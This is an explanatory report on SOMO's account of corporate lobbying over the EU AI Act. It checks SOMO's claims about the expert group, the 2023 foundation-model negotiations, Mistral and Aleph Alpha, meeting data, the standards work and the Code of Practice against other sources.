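# SOMO on corporate lobbying over the EU AI Act

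## What is SOMO, and what was at stake in the AI Act?

The Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations, known as SOMO after its Dutch name (Stichting Onderzoek Multinationale Ondernemingen), is a non-profit organisation in Amsterdam that investigates corporate power. In February 2026, it argued that large technology companies had weakened the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act while EU institutions were negotiating it, and had continued lobbying after it passed. The Act, in force since August 2024, sets rules for AI systems in the EU. Much of SOMO's evidence comes from Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), which researches and campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, and LobbyControl, a German lobbying watchdog that often publishes with CEO.

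### The organisation

Many people in the Netherlands sympathised with the reforms of Chile's President Salvador Allende, and the coup that overthrew him in 1973 led to wide criticism of the multinationals with interests there. SOMO's *FAQs* explain that several organisations then founded it as a research bureau to monitor such companies in what was called the Third World. SOMO's *About us* describes its present work as "action-oriented research" to restrain corporate power and transform the economic system. Its executive director, Audrey Gaughran, writes more bluntly in SOMO's *Annual Report 2025* that the aim is to end, or rather "transcend", capitalism. SOMO is a campaigning organisation that does research, and its account of the AI Act is intended to persuade.

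SOMO's funding rules, set out in *Funders*, exclude money from corporations, commercial enterprises and development banks. SOMO reported income of EUR 6.8 million for 2025, including EUR 3.1 million from foundations and EUR 2.6 million from governments. Its income had been EUR 8.7 million the year before, and it cut staff. Its 2026 budget is EUR 3.2 million, with no government funding.

Some of the 2025 grants went to SOMO's technology work. The Global Fund for a New Economy gave USD 47,000 for the lobbying series and an international meeting on monopoly power, and Luminate gave USD 400,000 over two years for a project titled "Dismantling the Power of Big Tech". SOMO complains that technology companies fund think tanks because the think tanks' analysis will mostly suit them. The same concern could be raised about SOMO, whose funders evidently share its view of Big Tech, although foundations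 do not sell the products that the Act regulates.

### From monopoly power to AI

SOMO came to AI through competition policy. SOMO's *Challenging Big Tech* uses "Big Tech" to mean Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google), Amazon and Meta, which SOMO says control whole markets. Amazon stands between sellers and shoppers, and Apple between app developers and iPhone owners, so each can collect fees or data. SOMO also objects to the five companies' takeovers, which it puts at more than 1,000 in ten years.

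SOMO saw generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, as the next market Big Tech was likely to take over. According to SOMO's *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI*, newcomers struggle to get the data, computing power and skilled staff they need. The large companies already hold the data and own the server farms, and some of them trade computing capacity for equity in AI laboratories or exclusive licences to the laboratories' models. SOMO's later *The real winners of the AI Race* found that, of the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups, 11 used Nvidia's specialised chips and 10 relied on Amazon, Microsoft and Google for infrastructure.

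That finding matters for regulation because governments often defend lighter rules as help for local challengers such as France's Mistral. If those challengers rent their computing from Big Tech, some of the benefit goes back to Big Tech. SOMO itself warns that subsidies and deregulation for "AI champions" could entrench the dominant firms. Its argument is about who gains from weak rules and doesn't establish who lobbied for them.

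SOMO's publications with a bearing on AI Act lobbying are few, and most approach it from the side:

- *Prevent Big Tech's takeover of genAI* (undated) presents a joint submission to the European Commission. It asks for action under merger and competition law and does not mention the AI Act.
- Silva, Vranken and Bank, in *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, examined undisclosed industry ties at workshops on a different law, the Digital Markets Act, which restricts dominant platforms. SOMO produced this investigation with CEO and LobbyControl; the version by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) dates from October of that year.
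- *The real winners of the AI Race* came out on 7 July 2025, the date on which Euronews (2025) covered it. Its subject is market power.
- SOMO's *The Big Tech Lobby Playbook* (February 2026) is a series of eight articles: case studies of the United States, Brazil, the EU, Kenya, Australia and India, an overview, and a piece on counter-strategies.

The EU case study, SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, is the main account. It covers the AI Act after two other digital laws, and its section on the Act is based on an interview with Bram Vranken, a researcher and campaigner at CEO. SOMO says it based the series as a whole on interviews with academics, activists and lawyers, supplemented by official documents, leaks and press reports. It uses "lobbying" to mean any activity aimed at influencing policy, including work through proxies and attempts to shape the public story. The overview article,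 SOMO's *Presenting the Big Tech Lobby Playbook*, cites the AI Act as an example of companies continuing to lobby on a law's technical implementation after losing, or partly losing, the vote.

It was Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) that investigated the lobbying during the negotiations. It published *The lobbying ghost in the machine* in February 2023, followed by *Byte by byte*, on the final stage of the talks. According to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*, CEO and LobbyControl also wrote the report on lobbying over the Act's Code of Practice. The two groups later analysed the Commission's plan to amend the Act. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* treats that analysis and SOMO's series as separate publications. SOMO's annual report for 2025 names no project on the AI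 Act or the Code.

The people overlap as well. Margarida Silva, a senior researcher at SOMO and a contact for the EU article, co-wrote the 2021 study *The Lobby Network* (Bank, Duffy and colleagues), which CEO and LobbyControl published. Max Bank, its first author, is the other named interviewee in SOMO's article. Claire Fernandez, who sits on SOMO's supervisory board, ran European Digital Rights until June 2025, and that network campaigned on the AI Act. These ties don't make the findings wrong, but they mean agreement between SOMO and CEO counts as one body of evidence rather than two.

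### How the Act works

The AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans some uses. High-risk systems, such as those used in employment, law enforcement or access to essential services, must meet the strictest requirements, and most other AI faces few obligations or none. Whether a product counts as high-risk therefore matters a good deal to the company behind it. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the disputes in the early negotiations were over which systems should count as high-risk, what obligations should apply to them, and whether companies could check their own compliance or would need an outside reviewer.

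Three institutions make EU law. The Commission, the EU's executive, drafts a proposal. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, each settle on their own version. Negotiators from all three then meet in closed talks called trilogues to agree on a single text. The public sees little of this stage as it happens, and the European Ombudsman has asked Parliament to consider publishing trilogue documents on its own initiative.

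The Commission's 2021 proposal suited software with one purpose. A tool that ranks job applicants has a known use, so lawmakers can place it in a risk tier and give duties to the company behind it. A general-purpose AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, has many uses, from writing birthday poems to ranking job applicants. If the duties apply only to the final application, they fall on the firm that builds or deploys it, which may know little about how the developer trained the model. If they apply to the model, the developer becomes responsible for risks in uses it did not choose, and the duties burden harmless uses too. Most of the 2023 fight over "foundation models", the term negotiators then used for much the same thing, was about how to divide this responsibility.

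The Act also leaves much of its detail to documents outside the law. It states requirements in general terms, and European standards bodies turn them into technical specifications called harmonised standards. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. The EU regulates many ordinary products this way. SOMO objects to this approach for AI because AI affects fundamental rights and industry often dominates the private bodies that write standards. Vranken told SOMO that the EU had never before used standard-setting for such rights. For general-purpose models, the nearest equivalent is the 2025 Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Providers that sign and follow it can use it to show compliance with the Act. A company can therefore gain from influencing the standards or the code even when the law itself is final.

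The timeline below draws mainly on SOMO's and CEO's accounts. cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* gives the date when the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. The last entry is based on the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2018 | The Commission sets up an expert group to write ethical guidelines for AI |
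| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| Late 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT; the Council proposes some high-risk requirements for general-purpose AI |
| June 2023 | Parliament agrees its position and the trilogue phase begins |
| December 2023 | The three institutions reach agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, criticises the Act in a report on competitiveness |
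| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models start to apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus, a package that would amend several digital laws, including the AI Act |
| July 2026 | The amendments to the AI Act enter into force and postpone its high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028 |

### How researchers measure lobbying

Most spending figures are based on the Transparency Register, the EU's public database of lobbying organisations. CEO and LobbyControl copy it daily into their own archive, LobbyFacts, because the official register does not keep past entries in a comparable form. Registrants report a band, such as EUR 500,000 to 599,999, rather than an exact sum. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), written with CEO, generally adds up the lower ends of these bands, which lowers its totals. Meta's entry, "€10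 million+", has no stated upper end.

The register has other weaknesses. It is voluntary and carries no fines. Since September 2021, organisations that consider themselves non-commercial, including think tanks, have declared their overall budget instead of a lobbying budget, so these totals exclude their efforts to influence policy. Each entry covers the latest year the registrant has declared, and registrants update their entries at different times.

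Declared lobbying budgets can be too high as well as too low. LobbyControl and CEO suspect widespread under-reporting, but they also excluded 16 of the 189 entries above EUR 1 million as implausibly high. When they complained to the register's secretariat in 2025, corrections worth EUR 47.7 million followed. Only EUR 2.45 million of this was additions; the rest was reductions and deleted entries. These errors are a reason not to treat every declared total as a minimum. They don't prove that companies overstate their budgets on the whole, since an absurdly large entry is easier to spot than one that is somewhat too small.

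The lobbying budgets in the register also cover everything an organisation lobbies on. No published total separates what Microsoft spends on the AI Act, for example, from what it spends on data-centre permits.

Meeting records track lobbying on AI more directly, because senior Commission officials and members of Parliament publish their meetings with lobbyists, usually with a topic. For its 2023 study, Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) used data scraped on 12 October 2023 by Parltrack, a project that collects parliamentary records. Out of 12,924 meetings in Parliament in 2023, CEO classed 277 as being about AI because the title or a related field mentioned it. That search would miss meetings about AI listed under a vaguer heading, and the records seldom show what anyone asked for.

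Broader counts also don't separate meetings by topic. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports that the Financial Times compared the register with meeting data from Parliament and the Commission and found 302 meetings for Google and its subsidiaries since the 2024 European election, 257 for Apple and 239 for Amazon. Each had more than any single European company, which *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) also reports. These meetings took place after lawmakers had finished with the original Act.

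Neither EU source covers meetings with national governments. This is a serious gap for the AI Act because those governments make up the Council, and France, Germany and Italy opposed strict binding rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. Access-to-documents requests can fill part of the gap. Corporate Europe Observatory used them to get papers on the companies' trilogue lobbying from the Swedish government, along with Commission minutes of a meeting with Microsoft. Such requests do not apply to individual members of Parliament. What officials release may also be incomplete. Silva and colleagues added a correction to their investigation after learning that the Commission had withheld the affiliations of most workshop participants.

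### What the industry declares

CEO and LobbyControl have published totals for the digital industry every two years, and Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* reports them together. SOMO's figure covers five companies, and the 2026 figure covers only the sector's largest spenders.

| Year | Whose spending | Declared, EUR million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
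| 2021 | Digital industry | 97 | Agence Europe |
| 2023 | Digital industry | 113 | Agence Europe |
| 2025 | Digital industry | 151 | Agence Europe |
| 2025 | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft | more than 35 | SOMO |
| 2026 | 23 largest technology lobbyists | 73 | LobbyControl |

The sector's total lobbying spending rose by more than half in four years. Corporate Europe Observatory attributes the first part of the increase mostly to Big Tech and notes that it coincided with the proposals to regulate general-purpose AI. But the same companies were also fighting the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, both of which the EU enacted in 2022, and the register cannot show which law the extra money was spent on.

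SOMO's figure for the five companies is consistent with the individual declarations. AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*, drawing on CEO and LobbyControl's data, puts Meta at EUR 10 million and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon at EUR 7 million each, or EUR 31 million together. The remaining large spenders ranged from EUR 2 million to EUR 4.5 million, so SOMO's total fits these figures if Google was near the top of that range. If SOMO added up the same entries, "in 2025" is slightly too precise, since some of the declarations may cover spending in 2024.

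The 2026 figure of EUR 73 million covers only registrants that declare at least EUR 1 million, so it does not show a fall from 151 million. On this narrower measure, LobbyControl and CEO found growth of 57.8 per cent since 2020, and technology ranked ahead of finance (66.75 million), energy (52 million) and chemicals and agribusiness (46.5 million). Amazon's budget had risen to EUR 9 million and Apple's to 8 million. Meta remained the largest single company, with 44 people working full-time or part-time on EU lobbying, according to BSS's *From potato chips to silicon chips* (2026). Meta's declared lobbying budget is larger than SOMO's total income for 2025.

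## What does SOMO say happened to the rules on foundation models in 2023?

SOMO's account begins in 2018, when the Commission gave industry most of the seats on an advisory group. SOMO thinks this led the Commission to regulate AI as a product and neglect human rights. Trade associations and think tanks then warned that regulation would make Europe lose the AI race. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, policymakers realised that the proposed law did not cover general-purpose models, and the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft flew in to meet commissioners and heads of state. France, Germany and Italy "suddenly" opposed strict binding rules for these models and asked for codes of conduct instead. SOMO says this approach "prevailed" in the December 2023 deal.

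Much of SOMO's account is accurate, but its count of experts and its ending are not. It also omits two European start-ups that Corporate Europe Observatory thinks were decisive.

### The expert group

SOMO says that 37 of the 56 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence represented the tech industry. But Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, told Parliament that the group ended with 50 experts: 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) also gives a total of 56 but counts only 26 of them as business representatives. Klöver and Fanta's *No red lines* also counts 26, but out of 52: 23 from companies and three from lobbying associations. The totals probably differ because some members left and the Commission replaced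 them.

None of these counts is close to 37. EUobserver found nine academics and civil society members whose institutions had funding ties to Big Tech, but adding them gives only 35, and SOMO lists them separately anyway. "Tech industry" is also too narrow a label for a group of businesses that included Airbus and BMW. Business had about half the seats, whereas SOMO's figure would give it two-thirds.

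Half is still a large share for companies in a group writing ethics guidelines, and EUobserver reports that the Commission originally planned for fewer companies and more civil society. Breton defended the mix by saying that the group also had to recommend investment policy and so needed firms of different sizes and sectors.

The best evidence of industry influence comes from the group's own members. The group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando to define "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. Their list included scoring citizens and automated facial identification. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry representatives threatened to walk out over the word "non-negotiable", and that the chair, a former Nokia executive, told him to remove it. The published guidelines contained no red lines. But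 when Google's representative proposed copying a passage from Google's own ethics guidelines, other members refused. According to Klöver and Fanta, two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, also threatened to leave if a section on long-term risks stayed in.

It is less clear how much of this carried over into the law. The European Commission calls the group's work "central" to its approach, and its 2021 proposal used five of the group's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. But the proposal also banned social scoring, one of the red lines the group had dropped. SOMO's larger claim is that an industry-dominated group led the Commission to choose product-safety law, but neither EUobserver nor Klöver and Fanta describe anyone in the group pressing for that choice.

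### The EUR 31 billion estimate

SOMO's main example of economic scaremongering is a figure from the Center for Data Innovation, part of a think tank that Big Tech helps fund. Mueller (2021), in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, predicted that the Act would cost the European economy EUR 31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20 per cent. Tech Monitor reported that the Commission called the estimate "flawed", but the Center stood by it.

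Mueller had based his figures on a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies did for the Commission's impact assessment. After his paper made headlines, CEPS (2021) responded publicly and stressed that the debate needed sound assessments of costs and benefits. CEPS's paying members include Google, Facebook and Microsoft, so a think tank's funders don't determine which side it takes in such a dispute.

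Mueller estimated the cost of the Commission's original proposal, which contained no duties for general-purpose models, so his figure does not cover the foundation model rules at issue in 2023. An industry article in The Parliament Magazine, *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, still used the figure in its title, while citing a DIGITALEUROPE estimate that complying with the Act costs EUR 3.3 billion a year. Over five years that would be EUR 16.5 billion, roughly half of Mueller's total, although the two estimates may not cover the same costs.

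### Lobbying before and after ChatGPT

General-purpose AI was on the agenda before ChatGPT, so SOMO's chronology is a little late. The Council's first compromise text mentioned it in November 2021, and in 2022 France, then chairing the Council, proposed requirements for its providers. In *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, Corporate Europe Observatory published documents showing how companies reacted. Google complained to the Commission that the French plan "completely shifts the burden" to providers. Microsoft told the Czech presidency, which followed the French, that the Act needed no section on general-purpose AI. The US government sent the Czechs an unofficial paper making much the same objection. In December 2022 the Council left the details to a later Commission act.

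For the same study, CEO counted the meetings on AI that members of Parliament had published by 16 January 2023 and sorted them by type of lobbyist. It repeated the count that October for *Byte by byte* and added the meetings of senior Commission officials.

| Whose meetings on AI | Period | Total | With companies and trade associations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of Parliament | To mid-January 2023 | 1,012 | 565 | 56% |
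| Members of Parliament | 2023, to October | 277 | 185 | 67% |
| Senior Commission officials | 2023, to autumn | 97 | 84 | 87% |

Vranken's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* rounds the last two shares down to 66 and 86 per cent. CEO later put the Commission's share for 2023 at 78 per cent. This lower figure probably covers the full year, but CEO published no count with it.

Corporate Europe Observatory shows that members of Parliament recorded 67 of the 277 meetings in March 2023, the month in which Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classing systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later chose lighter duties for foundation models instead, in a new Article 28b. After it settled its position in June, lobbyists turned to the Commission, where meetings on AI peaked in June and July. Google had ten meetings with commissioners or their staff that year, while all civil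 society organisations together had twelve.

The executives' visits took place in the same months. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Google's Sundar Pichai met three commissioners in one day and announced a voluntary "AI Pact" with one of them, Thierry Breton. SOMO writes that Microsoft's chief executive also visited, but *Byte by byte* says it was Microsoft's president.

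The papers that CEO obtained from the Swedish government show what the companies wanted from the trilogues. Google asked for rules covering only the most capable models, and only when they were used for high-risk purposes. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts. Google, Microsoft and Meta all opposed having to disclose copyrighted training material. Meta also sent governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' working format, with the positions of the Commission, Parliament and Council side by side. In the fourth column, where the agreed text would go, Meta put "Meta's suggestion", and it gave reasons for rewording dozens of provisions.

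On 13 October, Microsoft sent governments a revised position arguing that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models. The press did not report until four days later that negotiators were considering separate tiers of models. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks, which seems likely.

### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

*Trojan horses* (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024) argues that two European start-ups, Mistral AI in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, "tipped the scales", rather than American companies. It draws on research by LobbyControl and the French group Observatoire des Multinationales. SOMO's article mentions neither start-up. It moves directly from the American executives' visits to the change of position in Paris, Berlin and Rome, and comments that the lobbying "worked".

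Mistral was only months old and had 22 employees, but its main lobbyist was Cédric O, France's former secretary of state for digital affairs. While in office, O had called for more regulation of AI. In 2023 he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies attacked the draft rules, even though France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government. People from Mistral also dined with President Macron at the Élysée. Another guest, Stanislas Polu of the start-up Dust, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and the next week had seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it.

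Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a cabinet retreat. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI, not the models themselves. The German government took the same position. But Google and Microsoft had been making that argument for more than a year, so the shared position does not show who influenced the government.

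Both governments were receptive. In an internal memo from April 2023, officials at the German economy ministry recommended that the ministry make itself "visible" on AI because of the media coverage. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) also attributes the three governments' opposition to a desire to protect Mistral and Aleph Alpha. This does not account for Italy, which had no comparable company to defend. CEO says little about Italy beyond its part in an October meeting between the three governments and the tech industry.

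In February 2024, two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which invested EUR 15 million and would host Mistral's models on its servers. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi asked whether the two had already been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying for European independence. He reported that people involved in the Act had noticed the American companies lobbying less near the end, since Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. CEO provides no document showing when the talks began, so this remains a suspicion. Mistral also had its own reason to want lighter rules, because it sells models. It had raised EUR 105 million in its first weeks, seven times what Microsoft invested.

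### The case for lighter rules

Microsoft and Google wanted the duties to fall on the firm that puts a model to a specific use, and they had a serious argument. Microsoft said that a provider could not comply with any of the requirements for high-risk systems "without knowing the purpose" of the tool. Google told the Commission that the rules on data governance, human oversight and transparency would be difficult or impossible for general-purpose systems to meet in practice. It compared the planned top tier to regulating the details of how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the result.

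European governments also argued that strict rules could protect the American firms they were meant to restrain, because compliance costs weigh far more on a company of 22 people than on Google. O warned that Parliament's text would in effect prohibit European language models. The 150 companies predicted disproportionate costs and liability, and a "critical productivity gap" with the United States. Robert Habeck, the German economy minister, argued that Europe's future competitiveness depended on developing AI at home.

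These arguments are strongest for firms that build models. Most small European companies will build on other companies' models and take on whatever duties the developers avoid. That is why the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, advised its members against signing an industry letter that urged the EU to reject the proposals on general-purpose AI. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, expected Europe to end up with applications running on American models. If so, lighter duties for developers would mostly help American companies.

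A Stanford University study found that providers largely failed to meet the requirements in Parliament's draft, especially on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. Companies could cite this as proof that compliance would be hard, but it also showed how little they disclosed.

### Which version prevailed?

SOMO's claim about the outcome can be checked against the texts.

| | All general-purpose models | Extra duties |
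|---|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | Providers of foundation models show authorities the foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy | Generative models: disclose that content is AI-made and summarise copyrighted training data |
| France, Germany and Italy, late 2023 | Codes of conduct in place of strict binding rules | No binding tier |
| Final Act | Article 53: technical documentation, information for firms building on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content | Article 55, for models with "systemic risk": evaluation, adversarial testing, risk assessment and incident reporting |

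The EU did not adopt the self-regulation version. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) explains that Article 53 places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and Article 55 adds more for providers of the most powerful ones. *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology* (2024) notes that the Act backs its rules with substantial penalties. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) reports that the Commission appointed a panel of 60 independent experts in June 2026 to help enforce the Act, with a focus on general-purpose models.

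The final Act also has a separate top tier for the most powerful models, which Parliament's June draft lacked. The duties for that tier under Article 55 include adversarial testing and incident reporting.

Parliament failed to keep the duty to deal with risks to fundamental rights for models below the top tier, and Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) is right that mainly transparency rules were left. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). CEO said in early 2024 that only GPT-4 met this threshold, while *Taxonomy to Regulation* also counts Google's Gemini. A fixed threshold covers more models as training runs grow, but *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warns that it can also miss some, because newer "reasoning" models owe part of their ability to computation that the threshold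 may not count.

The start-ups were content with the final Act. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, called it "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis praised improvements made "on the finish line". SOMO could also point to the voluntary Code of Practice. CircleID's *Researchers Warn EU AI Rules Are Deepening Reliance on Big Tech* reports on a study by Alvaro Oleart and Alejandro Flores Moleón, who describe a hybrid system in which the regulated companies help implement the rules. But a provider that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act, because the three governments narrowed its binding rules but did not remove them.

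### Access and influence

The meeting counts are an uncertain guide to whether the companies' lobbying explains that narrowing, partly because so many meetings went unrecorded. In the period CEO studied, only the members steering a bill for their political groups had to report meetings, and some did so only after CEO contacted them. The far-right Identity and Democracy group reported no meetings on AI. Assistants, who do much of the drafting, did not have to report theirs. Transparency International EU's *Who really has the EU's ear?* adds that members log the same organisation under different names, which makes it hard to match meetings with the lobbying register.

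These gaps may make civil society's share of meetings look larger than it was. The Greens and the Left held nearly half of all civil society meetings in CEO's first dataset and only 13 per cent of those with industry. Transparency International EU's *MEPs and their lobby meetings, one year in* found that every member of the Greens' group in the current Parliament had published meetings, while 88 MEPs had declared none. If the Greens were equally diligent before, the true business share was probably higher than 56 or 67 per cent.

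Even a complete record would show only who had meetings. The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61 per cent of industry's meetings, and they proposed lighter duties for general-purpose AI than the Greens and the Left did. Lobbyists may have persuaded these members, or may have met them because they already agreed. Frequent meetings don't guarantee much either. The consumer organisation BEUC had 18 in the first dataset, second only to Google's 28.

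Documents are better evidence because they record requests, which can be compared with the law. In 2022, Microsoft wanted the Act to have no section on general-purpose AI, but it has one. Google asked negotiators in October 2023 to reject the top tier, but they kept it. The companies' joint campaign against copyright disclosure also failed. But the heaviest duties apply only to the most capable models, much as Microsoft had proposed. Companies also gained a lot on high-risk systems, where negotiators agreed that providers could judge for themselves whether a product in a listed category poses a significant risk. Parliament's legal service had objected that this left producers too much room to decide.

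Even when a company's request matches the final text, others may have backed it too, as people in Paris and Berlin backed narrowing the foundation-model rules. Polu's remark comes closer to showing cause and effect because he describes a government announcement a week after a request, but he had a stake in the outcome and was describing his own success. Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO) overestimated what the companies' access would achieve. In February 2023 it thought strict obligations for general-purpose AI were "highly unlikely" to come out of the trilogues, but ten months later the negotiators agreed on the obligations that became Article 55.

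## What does SOMO say happened after the law was passed?

SOMO says large technology companies "never stop lobbying". When they lose a vote, it says, they lobby the officials and technical bodies that put the law into practice, challenge decisions in court, or press lawmakers to undo what they agreed. SOMO's examples of court challenges involve other laws, such as the Digital Markets Act and a Kenyan cap on Uber's commissions. After the AI Act was passed, companies had three more chances to influence the rules: the technical standards for high-risk systems, the Code of Practice for general-purpose models, and the Digital Omnibus, which reopened the law itself. Most of the evidence on all three comes from CEO and LobbyControl.

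### Standards for high-risk systems

A standard for toys can specify which chemicals a manufacturer may use. A standard for Article 9 of the AI Act is harder to write, because the article requires that the risk a high-risk system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights be "acceptable". Legislators and judges normally settle questions such as how much bias is acceptable in software that ranks job applicants. SOMO also objects that the standards bodies make their decisions in private.

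*Bias baked in*, by Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO), adds that standards usually prescribe steps rather than results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, told CEO that a company could "tick all the boxes" for detecting bias and still sell a harmful system. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) is also concerned about fundamental rights but sees some advantage in standards, because a law containing every technical detail would be even more complex.

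The Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, publishes no list of participants, and its code of conduct forbids them from revealing who else attends. CEO therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people involved in the committee and found 143.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
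| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| All others | 29 | 20% |

CEO adds the first two groups to conclude that 55 per cent of the committee represents companies or consultancies. It has a reason to combine them, because insiders said that large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office. But consultants don't have to name their clients, so outsiders can't check how many of the 24 consultants spoke for large companies. Without the consultants, companies are the largest group but not a majority.

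The European Commission has given two different answers about the balance. Its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) acknowledged that industry had the majority and called this a "functional feature" of highly technical work. It also said the committee had more than 200 registered experts. In February 2026, the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. That figure came from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group sent out in March 2025. Some of the "independents" may be consultants whom CEO counted with industry, which would explain part of the difference. Civil society's share could be small on either count.

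Neither count shows that Big Tech has a majority. More than half of the corporate representatives CEO found were from European companies, while Microsoft had four current employees on the committee, Amazon two and Google at least one. CEO's evidence about how the committee works is stronger. National delegations hold the votes, and a company with offices in several countries can join several delegations. One expert described people from seven countries who expressed much the same opinion and turned out to have the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three delegations. Delegation heads had to present the position agreed in their country, but CEO's sources said they could still affect a debate through tone and timing.

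Groups representing consumers, workers, small firms and the environment receive EU money to take part, but they cannot vote. However, the European Commission points out that one of these groups, Small Business Standards, chairs the working group drafting the standards on risk management and quality management.

According to an expert who sat on both the European and the international committee, American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to use an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the Act's quality-management requirement. The standard, which a Microsoft employee had edited, covers how an organisation manages AI. It defines risk as risk to the organisation, not to the people its AI affects. The same expert warned that companies could have used such a definition to weigh human rights against profit. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 agreed to go through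 it line by line and depart from it where necessary. The companies didn't get what they wanted, but the dispute delayed the work by more than a year.

In July 2025, CEO complained to the Ombudsman. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, give access to minutes and working documents, and apply rules like those for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that the conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude the companies whose expertise the committee needed. This is not entirely convincing, since the Commission's own 2018 expert group on AI included Google. A better argument for the Commission is that it reviews the finished standards and can refuse to endorse them, and that Parliament and national governments can object to them afterwards.

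The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. Her letter in European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) said important issues remained, particularly the secrecy of agendas, minutes and membership. Her decision of 25 November 2026, summarised in European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their work before approving it. She also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and suggested how. The decision therefore rejected CEO's main allegation but gave some support to its concerns about transparency. It concerned the Commission's supervision, so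 it doesn't settle whether large companies dominate JTC 21.

### The Code of Practice

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, written with LobbyControl and published in April 2025, is the main investigation of lobbying over the Code. It uses interviews with participants and confidential lobbying papers from Google and Microsoft. It covers the third draft because the final text was not yet finished.

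Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, reported that the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the Code from September 2024, and that some 1,000 participants gave feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. The experts chairing the work included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

Companies that develop general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory found that nearly half of the reported invitees were American companies, 15 in all, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI. Mistral and other European developers were invited too. About 350 other organisations could attend only the larger meetings, where they submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they liked. They could not unmute themselves or write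 comments. Sources said that the organisers had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops but did not. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft. One participant said officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, denied any "structural favouring" and said that everyone could take part "through the same channels". The separate workshops make that hard to accept. A better defence is that the Act itself treats the groups differently. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, may invite developers to help draw up the Code, while others support the process. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told CEO that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, because the Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society. Google complained in January 2025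 that other participants heavily outweighed the developers.

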